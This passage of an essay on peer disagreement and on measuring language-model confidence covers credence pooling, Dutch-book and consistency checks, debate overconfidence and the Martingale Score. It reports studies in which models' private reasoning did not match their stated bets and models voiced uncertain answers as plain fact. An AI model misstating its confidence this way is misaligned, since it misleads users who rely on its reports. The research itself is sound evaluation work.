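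Conciliationism, the view that we should move towards the opinions of peers who disagree with us, also has to apply to itself. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that not everyone believes the equal weight view. A supporter whose credence in it is 0.9 would have to drop to 0.5 after meeting an equally able critic whose credence is 0.1. Bogardus (2009), who defends equal weight, answers the charge of self-defeat by distinguishing between what we know through reports and what we know by direct acquaintance.

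Christensen accepts that he has to lower his confidence in conciliationism. He told the interview site 3:16 AM that he is significantly less sure of it than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, and joked that he is probably still a bit surer than it allows. Lowering his confidence seems right, because a view can be true even if nobody is in a position to be certain of it. But someone who is 50% confident that they should move towards their peers' views still has no obvious way to decide how far to move.

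### How to combine two credences

Suppose one philosopher has a credence of 0.9 in a claim and another has 0.6. Their simple average is 0.75. Another method is to average the logarithms of the odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.9 means odds of 9 and a credence of 0.6 means odds of 1.5. The average is

$$\frac{\ln 9 + \ln 1.5}{2} = \frac{2.197 + 0.405}{2} = 1.301$$

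which converts back to a credence of

$$p = \frac{e^{1.301}}{1 + e^{1.301}} \approx 0.79$$

Averaging the log-odds gives extreme opinions more influence than a simple average does. For credences of 0.99 and 0.5, the simple average is about 0.75 and the log-odds average is 0.91. The extra influence is sensible if the first person has strong evidence, but risky if that person is overconfident. Someone with a credence of exactly 1 has infinite odds and would determine the result alone.

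On the other hand, the log-odds method handles new evidence better. Suppose the philosophers with credences of 0.9 and 0.6 learn something that they agree cuts the odds to a third of their previous value. Their credences fall to 0.75 and 0.33, which average to 0.54. If they had averaged first and then updated, the result would have been 0.50. The log-odds method gives 0.55 in either order.

Both methods give a result between the two original credences, which isn't always appropriate. If the philosophers started from even odds and then found independent evidence, we should multiply their odds. That gives 9 × 1.5 = 13.5, or a credence of about 0.93, which is higher than either philosopher's own. The right method therefore depends on how much of their evidence the two share. Elga also warns against treating equal weight as simply a rule of averaging, since the same adviser may be a peer in arithmetic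 and less than a peer in ethics.

### Why 60% of philosophers doesn't mean a 60% chance

The survey counted how many philosophers hold each view, so it doesn't supply the credences that these methods need. For example, if 60% of philosophers lean towards a claim with a credence of 0.55 and the other 40% reject it with a credence of 0.2, their average credence is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.41. On average, the group thinks the claim is probably false, even though a clear majority leans towards it.

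The share also doesn't show how likely the claim is to be true, which depends on how good philosophers are at answering such questions. Suppose that a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, and that each philosopher has the same probability *r* of answering correctly, independently of the others. If one answer wins by *m* votes, the odds that it is correct are

$$\left(\frac{r}{1-r}\right)^{m}$$

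The jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, assumes that each voter independently has the same probability *r* of being right. If *r* is 0.6 and ten philosophers vote 6 to 4, the odds that the majority is right are (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25, which is a 69% chance. The exponent is the margin of two votes. If a thousand philosophers split in the same proportion, 600 to 400, the margin is 200 votes. The majority would then be more than 99.9% likely to be right even if *r* were only 0.51, and more than 99.9% likely to be wrong if *r* were 0.49.

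Neither of the last two figures is believable, because philosophers don't reach their opinions independently. They read the same papers and learn from one another. About 80% of the survey's respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition, and more than half worked in the United States. As Kelly says, agreement is weaker evidence the less independently people arrived at it. Suppose the errors of any two among 1,000 judges have a correlation of 0.1. Their average opinion is then only about as reliable as the average of

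$$\frac{1000}{1 + 999 \times 0.1} \approx 10$$

independent judges. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, but it shows how little a large survey may add to a small one.

### Which experts, and how good are they?

Perhaps a model should rely only on specialists. Among respondents who chose a side on Newcomb's problem, 77% of decision theorists would take both boxes, compared with 54% of other philosophers. That looks like a good reason to lean towards taking both boxes.

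Among those who took a side on God's existence, 78% of philosophers of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other respondents. A likely explanation is that religious people are more inclined to enter the philosophy of religion. The survey can't show whether specialists got their views from studying the subject or chose the subject because of their views. Self-selection is probably a smaller worry for Newcomb's problem, since few people are likely to have had firm opinions about it before studying it. Still, students who find the usual arguments for taking both boxes unconvincing may be less likely to stay in the field.

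It is also hard to tell how reliable the specialists are. We can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but Kelly notes that such records are much harder to get in metaphysics. Christensen thinks that even the best philosophers make mistakes "pretty frequently". Bourget and Chalmers's survey offers some support for this, because the order of its questions affected some answers. Among philosophers who took a side, 78% or 89% would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, depending on whether the question came before or after a similar one about pushing a man off a bridge. Bourget and Chalmers found no effect this strong for most of the other pairs of questions they tested.

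*What do philosophers believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) reports that philosophers' beliefs about the distribution of views in their field were quite inaccurate. Alongside its 2009 survey of those views, PhilPapers had asked people to predict the results, and 727 did so. Someone who defers to the profession from memory may therefore be wrong about which view, if any, most philosophers hold.

These doubts about the experts don't make a dissenter more credible. If philosophers do little better than chance on Newcomb's problem, a newcomer has no reason to expect to do better than they do. A newcomer who favours one answer should therefore move their credence in it towards 0.5.

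### Why a language model's opinion isn't simply one more vote

A philosopher who disagrees with a colleague has usually done some thinking that the colleague hasn't. A language model's contribution is less clear, because it learned about Newcomb's problem largely from the writings of the philosophers whose views it would weigh.

Kelly compares the evidence an opinion provides to that of litmus paper, whose colour is evidence only because it reliably indicates whether a liquid is acid. He also imagines a weather machine that enters a certain state before rain and is right 70% of the time. If a human forecaster is right equally often, he sees no reason to treat the forecaster's opinion as a different kind of evidence. This account applies to language models whether or not they have beliefs. By this standard, a model's verdict on free will deserves weight only if such verdicts tend to be true,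 and nobody has an answer key to check them against.

A model's verdict may reflect only what was in its training text. Suppose the experts' pooled credence in a claim is 0.6, and a model that has learned from their writings also arrives at 0.6. If the model treated its own verdict as independent evidence, it would multiply the odds (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25) and raise its credence to 0.69, but only by counting the same evidence twice. If it consulted ten copies of itself and counted each one as independent evidence alongside the experts' view, the odds would be 1.5 to the power of 11, or about 86, and its credence would reach 0.99.

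Averaging is safer, but it can still count one source too many times. A philosopher with a credence of 0.6 and one model with 0.9 average to 0.75. With ten copies of the model, the average rises to 0.87. Kelly says that when two equally reliable thermometers read 68 and 72 degrees, we should trust them equally. Ten copies of one model are more like ten readings of the same thermometer, which all share its faults. Models from different companies are more independent than copies, though they learn from much of the same text. Kelly also describes two careless peers who meet and confirm each other's mistake, which is a real risk when one model checks another.

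A model's verdict may still add something. Kelly once argued, partly from a worry about double-counting, that a person's opinion shouldn't affect yours if you already have all of that person's evidence. He now thinks it usually should, because it bears on whether you weighed the evidence correctly. Similarly, a model that really assessed the arguments might find a flaw that most philosophers had missed, and its verdict would then deserve some independent weight.

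A reader can't tell from a model's verdict alone whether it merely repeats the most common conclusion in its training text, which isn't a representative sample of expert opinion. A prolific author or a popular website can take up far more of that text than a philosopher who wrote one careful paper. If the model repeats a prolific author's view, a user who then reads that author may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

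### When could a model reasonably depart from the experts?

A model has good reason to disagree with the experts if it finds an error that other people can check. Suppose an influential argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem rested on a miscalculated probability. The model could show the correct calculation, and philosophers on both sides could confirm it. If competent readers independently rejected the correction, the model should become less confident, as Kelly's mathematician should, even if the correction was right.

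New evidence can also justify departing from expert opinion. In 2020, 65% of the philosophers who answered a question about fish accepted or leaned towards the view that some fish are conscious, and 15% rejected it. If biologists have since learned something important about the nerves of fish, a model with access to that finding needn't match the 2020 figures. Its confidence should still depend on whether the specialists have seen the new findings and kept their views.

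A model may sometimes discount a group of experts because of how people came to join it. Theists, for example, may be more likely than others to become philosophers of religion. That is a reason to give more weight to other informed people or to move towards 0.5, but not to favour the answer the model already preferred. A good record on similar questions would more directly justify confidence in its own answer. A model that is usually right about formal logic can have some confidence on a philosophical question that depends on logic, but that record is much weaker evidence that it can weigh a promise against the good of strangers.

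To justify confidence on a question that divides expert philosophers, a model would need some sign that its reasoning is reliable on that kind of question. Producing an argument that seems convincing isn't enough, because working out an answer can make a model's confidence a worse guide to whether the answer is correct, as *Beyond Calibration* found on logic questions.

Philosophers lean towards taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and decision theorists lean that way more strongly, but it is unclear how much of the specialists' agreement comes from shared training or from who stays in the field. If the question has an answer, a credence between 0.5 and 0.75 in taking both boxes seems reasonable, though this is a rough judgement. A model with a credence of 0.4 is slightly outside that range, and a modest argument of its own might justify the difference. To justify a credence of 0.05, the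 model would need to have found a mistake that decision theorists have missed for half a century.

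## How can confidence be tested without an answer key?

Nobody can mark a model's answer to Newcomb's problem right or wrong, but researchers can compare it with the model's answers to related questions, its opponent's confidence in a debate, the opinion the model reaches after more reasoning, and the split in people's opinions.

### Betting against a model

Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.7 to the claim that nobody has free will and, in a separate conversation, 0.5 to the claim that somebody does. If each credence is the price at which the model would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 when the claim is true, a bettor can sell the model both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of the claims is true, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents whether or not anybody has free will.

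A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of credences is open to a Dutch book if and only if it breaks the laws of probability. To find one, a bettor only has to know how the claims are logically related.

If the two credences add up to less than 1, the bettor buys both tickets instead of selling them. This guarantees a profit only if one of the tickets must pay, which may not be true for contested questions. Someone who follows Field might have a credence of 0.3 that a well-off earner must give $20,000 and 0.2 that the earner need not. A bettor could buy both tickets for 50 cents and collect $1 if there is a fact of the matter. If there is none, perhaps neither ticket pays, and the bettor loses 50 cents. A total below 1 may therefore express doubt that the question has an answer, but a total above 1 is a mistake even by Field's laws.

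Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied logical checks to AI systems whose answers people can't easily verify. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup should give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model gives a lower figure, at least one of its forecasts must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

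A highly skilled system can still fail a consistency test. Fluri and his co-authors tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, on 200,000 positions without pawns. Rotating or mirroring such a position doesn't change who is winning. Yet Leela's evaluations, on a scale from −1 to 1, differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten checks on forecasts of real events. They counted a failure when the inconsistency was at least as bad as giving 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed four of the checks on questions from forecasting websites:

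| Check | What coherence requires | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Credences in *P* and not-*P* add up to 1 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of *P* get the same credence | 56% |
| Consequence | If *P* implies *Q*, then *Q* is at least as likely as *P* | 27% |
| Conditional | Credence in *P*, times credence in *Q* given *P*, equals credence in "*P* and *Q*" | 41% |

The conditional check is easy to apply to philosophy. If a model has a credence of 0.8 that determinism is true, and a credence of 0.5 that nobody is free given that determinism is true, it must give 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the claim that determinism is true and nobody is free.

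Once the events had happened, Paleka and colleagues compared coherence with accuracy. Models that did better on the conditional check also tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations on the same two sets were 0.60 and −0.36, so a model that gives consistent answers to a question and its negation may be no more accurate than one that doesn't.

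A model can also pass many checks without considering the questions. One that answers 50% to everything satisfies seven of the ten, including negation and paraphrase. It fails the conditional check, which requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because it would answer 0.5. *Position* raises a similar worry that models trained to be consistent could settle on answers so cautious that they never contradict one another. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove one kind of inconsistency, the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks.

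### How incoherent are recent models?

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against each of 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked 14 related questions about the next day, each in a separate session. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave probabilities of 0.400 and 0.383 to two ranges that didn't overlap, but 0.817 to the two ranges combined. The combined probability should have been the sum of the first two, 0.783.

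The guaranteed profit is

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_{i} b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

*p* is the model's probability for event *i*, and *b* is the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. *M* is 1 if the event happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The formula finds the bettor's worst outcome for each possible set of bets and picks the set whose worst outcome is best for the bettor.

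Without the cap on total stakes, the bettor could increase any sure gain without limit by betting more, so *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a Dutch book only as a yes-or-no test. Capping the stakes makes the profit a measure of how far the credences are from being coherent. In the free-will example, the bettor stakes $1 on each of two tickets and gains 20 cents, a profit of 0.1 per dollar staked. This equals the amount each credence has to fall, from 0.7 to 0.6 and from 0.5 to 0.4, for the two to add up to 1.

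The profits ranged from 0.002 per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 against Mistral Small 3.2, although the models' Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216. Andrews and Sarkar found that 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five runs, so its incoherence wasn't mainly random noise. A model can have high sampled confidence on every question in a set and still give answers that don't fit together.

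Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent. A note that the user's phone battery was at 70% had this effect, and a remark from a user who admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70% had a larger one. The incoherence almost disappeared when one prompt contained all 14 questions, evidently because the model could then make its answers agree. To test whether a model has a settled view on a contested question, researchers should therefore ask about it in separate sessions.

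*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that incoherent answers may come from the method used to read a model's confidence rather than from incoherent beliefs. *Beyond Calibration* provides some evidence for this. For one open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, the violation of the negation rule was 0.293 when measured from token probabilities but only 0.122 when measured from stated confidence.

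Andrews and Sarkar also built the stock-market questions themselves, so they knew exactly how the questions were related, an advantage that philosophy lacks. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tries something similar in ethics by translating models' moral answers into logical formulas. In one scenario, the answer to one prompt treated respecting a person's right to the truth as an absolute duty. The answer to another treated telling the truth as something that might become a duty, but only under certain conditions. The answer to a third made the morality of the decision depend entirely on the individual's own values.

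The first two of those answers conflict only if "respecting the right to the truth" and "telling the truth" are the same duty, which the analysis has to assume. Someone could argue that a doctor may respect a patient's right to the truth by waiting until the patient asks. So a coherence test in ethics can depend on a disputed reading of the answers, although plain cases, such as a model giving 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation, don't have this problem.

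### Two sides that can't both win

In a debate with one winner, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used this to test the confidence of ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Different models were paired for 60 debates on six policy motions, and each was assigned a side. The two models wrote their opening speeches at the same time, then wrote a rebuttal and a final speech after seeing all the speeches from earlier rounds. After each speech, each model placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning and explained its reasoning.

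Prasad and Nguyen also ran 60 debates in each of three other set-ups, in which a model faced a copy of itself. The table shows the average bets:

| Debate | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies, told the opponent is equally able | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, with each side's bets visible to the other | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
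| Copies, told the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Exactly half of the debaters win, so the average bet should be 50%. By the end, the models were overconfident by 33 points on average, which we can calculate without knowing who won any debate. This is useful because the AI judges that Prasad and Nguyen tried often disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. These judges favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. A model that knew this might reasonably bet 70% when opposing, but it should then bet 30% when proposing, so the average would still be 50%.

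In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended more than 75% confident that they would win. Neither model had seen the other's latest speech when it placed its bet, so both could have had good reason to think they were ahead. Prasad and Nguyen therefore go too far in calling this result mathematically impossible. But because only one side can win each debate, the models could not have been right as often as their bets implied.

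The rise in confidence is harder to justify than its starting level. Models that began at 50% because the prompt told them their chance of winning was 50% had risen to 57.1% by the end of a debate against an identical opponent. This may be because each model spent the debate arguing for its own side. Prompting models to think through both why they would win and why the opponent could win cut the total rise to 3 percentage points, compared with 10 or 11 in most other set-ups.

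People are also overconfident to some degree. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The students' estimates had a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the models' opening bets, so the models were more uniformly overconfident.

The bets may not always have been sincere, either. When a model's private explanation included a number, that number did not match the bet 9.4% of the time in debates between different models, and 20.4% of the time when the opponent could see the bets.

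The study's main limitation for contested questions is that it measured how confident models were of winning a debate, which is different from being right. A good lawyer can expect to win a case she privately thinks is weak, and these models hadn't chosen their sides. To adapt the test to Newcomb's problem, researchers could have one copy of a model argue for taking B alone and another argue for taking both boxes, then ask each copy how likely its answer is to be correct. If the copies answered 0.8 and 0.75, the total of 1.55 would show that arguing for an answer had made the model too sure of it. The ten models tested also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

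### Opinions that drift in a predictable direction

A model can become more confident without any opponent, simply by reasoning at length. That is no fault if it finds good arguments. But a rational credence should already allow for the arguments that its holder expects to find. Let *A* be the claim that eating meat is wrong, and let *E* be the event that further thought turns up a good argument for it. By the laws of probability,

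$$P(A) = P(E)\,P(A \mid E) + P(\text{not-}E)\,P(A \mid \text{not-}E)$$

The right-hand side is the average credence the person expects to have after thinking. Someone who starts at 0.6 and sees a 50% chance of finding an argument that would raise this to 0.8 must therefore drop to 0.4 if they don't find one. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected future value equals its present value.

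If a model starts at 0.6 on many questions with no settled answer and reasoning raises its credence to 0.75 on average, its credence isn't a martingale, because the expected later value differs from the starting value. Either the model should have started higher or its reasoning favours the side it already leaned towards. The mistake is especially clear on the expressivist reading, which treats moral confidence as a forecast of one's own later judgement, because the model's forecast was wrong.

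He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. For each question they record the credence *b* before a stretch of reasoning and the change *d* that the reasoning brings. They then fit a straight line that predicts the change from the starting credence:

$$d = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \varepsilon$$

The Martingale Score *M* is the slope of the line, β₁. With a bar for the average over all questions, it is

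$$M = \frac{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)(d_i - \bar d)}{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}$$

A rational reasoner's expected score is zero. A positive score means high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, for example, a credence of 0.8 might rise by 0.03 while one of 0.3 falls by 0.02.

He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, on decisions about whether to accept research papers, and on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state opinions they hold and invite others to argue against them. The table shows the scores for ordinary step-by-step reasoning with no special instructions:

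| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 |

Every model had a higher score on the value-laden questions than on forecasting. Averaged across all the instructions that He and colleagues tried, the score for step-by-step reasoning was 0.103 on ChangeMyView and 0.037 on forecasting. These scores are for a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up. If a score of 0.1 held for ten steps, a gap of 0.1 between two credences would grow to about 0.26. Telling the models to be critical of their prior opinions made little difference, and it didn't clearly help on ChangeMyView.

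On forecasting questions, set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores, which suggests that the measure detects something harmful. He et al. didn't find this link for the paper decisions, and nobody can test for it on ChangeMyView, which has no answer key. The result for value-laden questions therefore rests on the assumption that predictable drift is as bad a sign there as in forecasting. That seems reasonable, since the argument for the martingale rule doesn't depend on the subject.

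The score can be zero even in the kind of case it was designed to detect. Suppose reasoning raises a model's credence from 0.6 to 0.75, from 0.2 to 0.35, and from 0.4 to 0.55. The increase is 0.15 wherever the model starts, so the slope and the score are both zero. The drift appears only in the line's intercept, β₀. Researchers who want to catch this kind of bias need to report the average change as well as the slope.

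The score may also not measure the reasoning model's own credence. He and colleagues had a second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and give its own credence after each step. These ratings show how far the reasoning would shift a reader's opinion, which matters to users. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who rated only about 20 problems each. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses no judge and instead tracks the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers as it reads its own earlier output.

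It may even be unclear whether a model's beliefs before and after deliberation belong to the same believer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that models' beliefs change meaningfully as they deliberate, and suggests that it can be useful to distinguish the beliefs of one running copy from those of the underlying model. Even with that distinction, a user who asks for a considered answer will tend to come away more confident in the model's initial view than one who asks for a quick answer.

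### Scoring against human disagreement

The measurements so far compare models with themselves or with other models. Researchers can also compare a model's confidence in each answer with the share of people who choose it. If a share *h* of people choose an answer and the model gives it credence *p*, a simple score is the squared difference (*p* − *h*)², where lower is better.

Among the surveyed philosophers who took a side on Newcomb's problem, 44% chose box B alone. The score is the squared difference between a model's credence and that share, so lower is better. A model that gives B alone a credence of 0.95 scores 0.26, while one that gives it 0.6 scores 0.03. In effect, this is the Brier score with a randomly chosen philosopher's answer in place of the outcome, so a model scores best by reporting the share of philosophers who chose that answer, here 0.44.

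Burleigh, a researcher at the education non-profit Khan Academy, shows what happens to ordinary calibration figures when people disagree. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, had three small models judge whether students had shown that they understood a point in mathematics. Three expert annotators had already made each of the 2,100 judgements, and the majority view served as the key. The annotators were unanimous on 1,887 judgements and split two to one on 213:

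| Model | Calibration error, unanimous | Calibration error, split | Mean confidence, unanimous | Mean confidence, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.051 | 0.209 | 91% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.094 | 0.180 | 82% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.066 | 0.374 | 99% | 98% |

All three models were less confident on cases where the annotators disagreed, though Gemini's confidence was only slightly lower. Burleigh warns that the models may not have recognised the ambiguity, since something simpler, such as a longer conversation, could make a case harder for both models and people.

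The majority of a split panel is an unreliable answer key, so the calibration errors on the split cases don't establish that the models were badly overconfident. Suppose a model is right on 83% of these cases, as its confidence implies, and the majority is right on 75%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the model will agree with the majority when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.83 × 0.75 + 0.17 × 0.25 = 66.5% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model would then look overconfident by more than 16 percentage points.

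Another test compares Claude's confidence with the share of annotators who agreed with it. On split cases, at most two of the three agreed, so Claude's average confidence of 83% was well above the 67% that would have matched the most popular answer. This too is only a rough sign of overconfidence, because three people are a small sample. If 85% of all expert annotators would give one answer, a panel of three will still split about 38% of the time. Burleigh also used only criteria on which annotators mostly agreed, so the study provides little evidence about questions that divide people as evenly as Newcomb's problem does.

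### Rewarding sincere answers

Comparisons with human opinion are worth less if people don't report what they really think. Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist at MIT, proposed a remedy in 2004 that he called the Bayesian truth serum. It asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else's answers will divide. A person gains points if their answer turns out to be more common than people predicted, and loses points if their prediction was inaccurate. For someone who chooses answer *k* and predicts shares *y*, the score is

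$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k} + \sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

where *x̄* is the actual share of people who gave each answer and *ȳ* is the average prediction (a geometric mean). The second part is at most zero, and it reaches zero when the person predicts the shares exactly.

Suppose 55% of a group would take both boxes and 45% would take only box B, but the average predictions were 65% and 35%. Choosing only box B scores ln(0.45/0.35) = 0.25, and choosing both boxes scores ln(0.55/0.65) = −0.17. Calculating these scores doesn't require knowing which choice is rational.

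This encourages honesty because a person's own opinion is some evidence of how common that opinion is. Someone who favours B alone will usually expect more people to share that view than someone who favours both boxes will. Each person should therefore expect their own sincere answer to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. Prelec proved that honesty gives the best expected score if everyone else answers honestly. The proof assumes a large group of people who start with the same expectations about how opinions are distributed and update them rationally.

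These assumptions fit language models badly. A thousand copies of one model don't provide a thousand separate opinions, and a score gives a model no incentive unless someone trains the model to maximize it. The assumptions may not fit philosophers either, since those who predicted the results of the 2009 survey were often far off.

In later work with Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, Prelec used people's answers and their predictions of others' answers to look for correct answers. If you ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many say yes and expect almost everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect most people to get it wrong. "No" is therefore more popular than people predicted, which is a clue that it is right. The method works when the people who know the answer also know why others miss it. In Newcomb's problem, both camps believe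 they understand the other's mistake, so a surprisingly popular answer would be a much weaker clue.

The objection to measuring a model's confidence against human opinion is that the model can match that opinion and still be wrong. In some disputes that were later settled, a large majority of informed people had been wrong. If a model found a real flaw in the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and lowered its credence in that answer to 0.1, its score against philosophers would get worse. The score also depends on which people are chosen for comparison. A model that gives both boxes 0.77 exactly matches the decision theorists who took a side, but is 23 percentage points above other philosophers.

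### Coherent and still too confident

A model's credences can be coherent without being justified. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.95 to taking B alone in Newcomb's problem and 0.05 to taking both boxes. It gives the same figures however the question is worded, whichever side it has just argued for, and however long it reasons. No bettor can make a sure profit from it. If two copies argued opposite sides, their credences in their own sides would add up to 1, and the model's Martingale Score would be zero. Andrews and Sarkar remark that a forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would also be perfectly coherent.

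Comparing this model's answer with philosophers' views would show that it is unusual, but not that it is wrong, because a model that had found a mistake everyone else had missed would look just as unusual. A second model that just as consistently assigned 0.95 confidence to taking both boxes would pass the same tests of coherence and stability as the first, although at most one of the two can be right.

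## Do a model's words match the confidence behind them?

Most people who ask a chatbot whether free will exists never see a probability, so they judge how sure the model is from words such as "clearly", "probably" and "arguably". Those words can mislead even when the model's stated probabilities are well calibrated. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that reports 70% confidence on each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, which is perfect calibration, but states every answer as plain fact. A user who saw only the answers would have no warning that 15 of them were wrong.

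To say that a model's words misrepresent its confidence, though, we have to assume that it has some.

### Does a model have any confidence to express?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute a credence to a model mean it literally. Researchers attribute confidence about films and physics, not just about which token comes next, which counts against reading "the model is 75% confident" as shorthand for the probability of its next token. Those who want honest models also worry that a model could look calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has a real credence that the number could misreport. This counts against reading the number as just a useful output that the model has learned to produce, whether or not it reflects an inner state.

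Researchers who call a model confident can mean it literally and still be wrong. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, but find the evidence inconclusive. They set aside what models say about themselves, because a system trained to imitate human writing might talk about being confident whether or not it had credences. A more promising argument is that credences could best explain what models can do. For example, a model that accurately describes a simulated space after exploring it by typing "move left" and "move right" may have credences about where things are, or it may be relying on statistical patterns in text.

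Researchers can train a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement the model is processing is true, and the probe does better than chance. This suggests that the model has some attitude to the statement, though not necessarily belief. Keeling and Street point out that a probe would also work on a model that had only desires, if it tended to desire what was true. Even if the attitude is like belief, it might not come in degrees the way confidence does.

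They also doubt the usual ways of measuring a model's confidence. When a model states a figure, it might have stated a different one on the same occasion. Token probabilities are probabilities of words, so they don't directly give the model's credence in a claim. If a model gives 70% to "Yes" and 12% to "probably" as the first word of its answer, it is unclear how to combine the two into a credence.

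Sampled confidence does better, but it depends on settings that the user chooses. One of them, the temperature *T*, controls how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible tokens. If *x* is a token's raw score, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose a model answers Newcomb's problem with a single token, picking box B alone in 70% of runs and both boxes in 30% at a temperature of 1. It would pick box B alone in 84% of runs at a temperature of 0.5 and in 60% at a temperature of 2, although nothing inside the model has changed. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all possible tokens. They say that even then, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should reveal a credence.

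That gap is a particular problem for contested questions. A person with a credence of 0.6 that taking B alone is right would recommend it every time a friend asked, because it always seems the better choice. If a model works the same way, its sampled confidence will be 100% when its credence is 0.6. Comparing a model's wording with its repeated answers is still worthwhile, even if models have no credences, because a user who reads a flat verdict would want to know whether the model would have given the opposite verdict on another try.

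### Comparing a sentence with repeated answers

Faithful calibration is the match between how decisive a sentence sounds and how stable the answer is across runs. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured it in 16 models. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash split each answer into separate claims and rate how decisive each one sounded, from 0 to 1. They then generated 20 more answers to the same question, and Gemini judged whether each one supported the claim. Support counts as 1, contradiction as 0, and an answer that does neither as 0.5. The average is the model's confidence in the claim. An answer with *N* claims then scores

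$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\mathrm{dec}_n - \mathrm{conf}_n\right|$$

where "dec" is the decisiveness of a claim and "conf" the confidence in it.

Suppose a model answers, "William Newcomb devised this problem, and the player should probably take only B." Gemini rates the first claim 1.0 for decisiveness and the second 0.7. All 20 further answers support the first claim, so the confidence in it is 1.0. Ten support the second, six favor taking both boxes and four favor neither choice, so the confidence in it is (10 + 4 × 0.5)/20 = 0.6. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.1, which average 0.05, so the answer scores 0.95. Without "probably", the second gap would be 0.4 and the score 0.80.

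The method needs no answer key, because calculating the score doesn't require knowing what the player should do. But background facts can raise the score. If the model had stated nine well-known facts about the problem and then an unhedged verdict in which its confidence was 0.6, it would have scored 0.96. Answers to philosophical questions often contain a lot of background, so it would be better to score only the verdict in these answers.

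To score a model on a whole set of questions, Liu and colleagues sort its answers into ten bands by confidence and give each band equal weight. This prevents a model that is nearly always consistent from getting a high score just by always sounding sure. A perfect match scores 1, and they treat 0.5 as roughly the score of wording that has no relation to confidence. That is right for a model that states everything flatly, but other kinds of uninformative wording do better. If every claim has the same decisiveness *d*, the expected score is

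$$1 - \int_0^1 |d - v|\,dv = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

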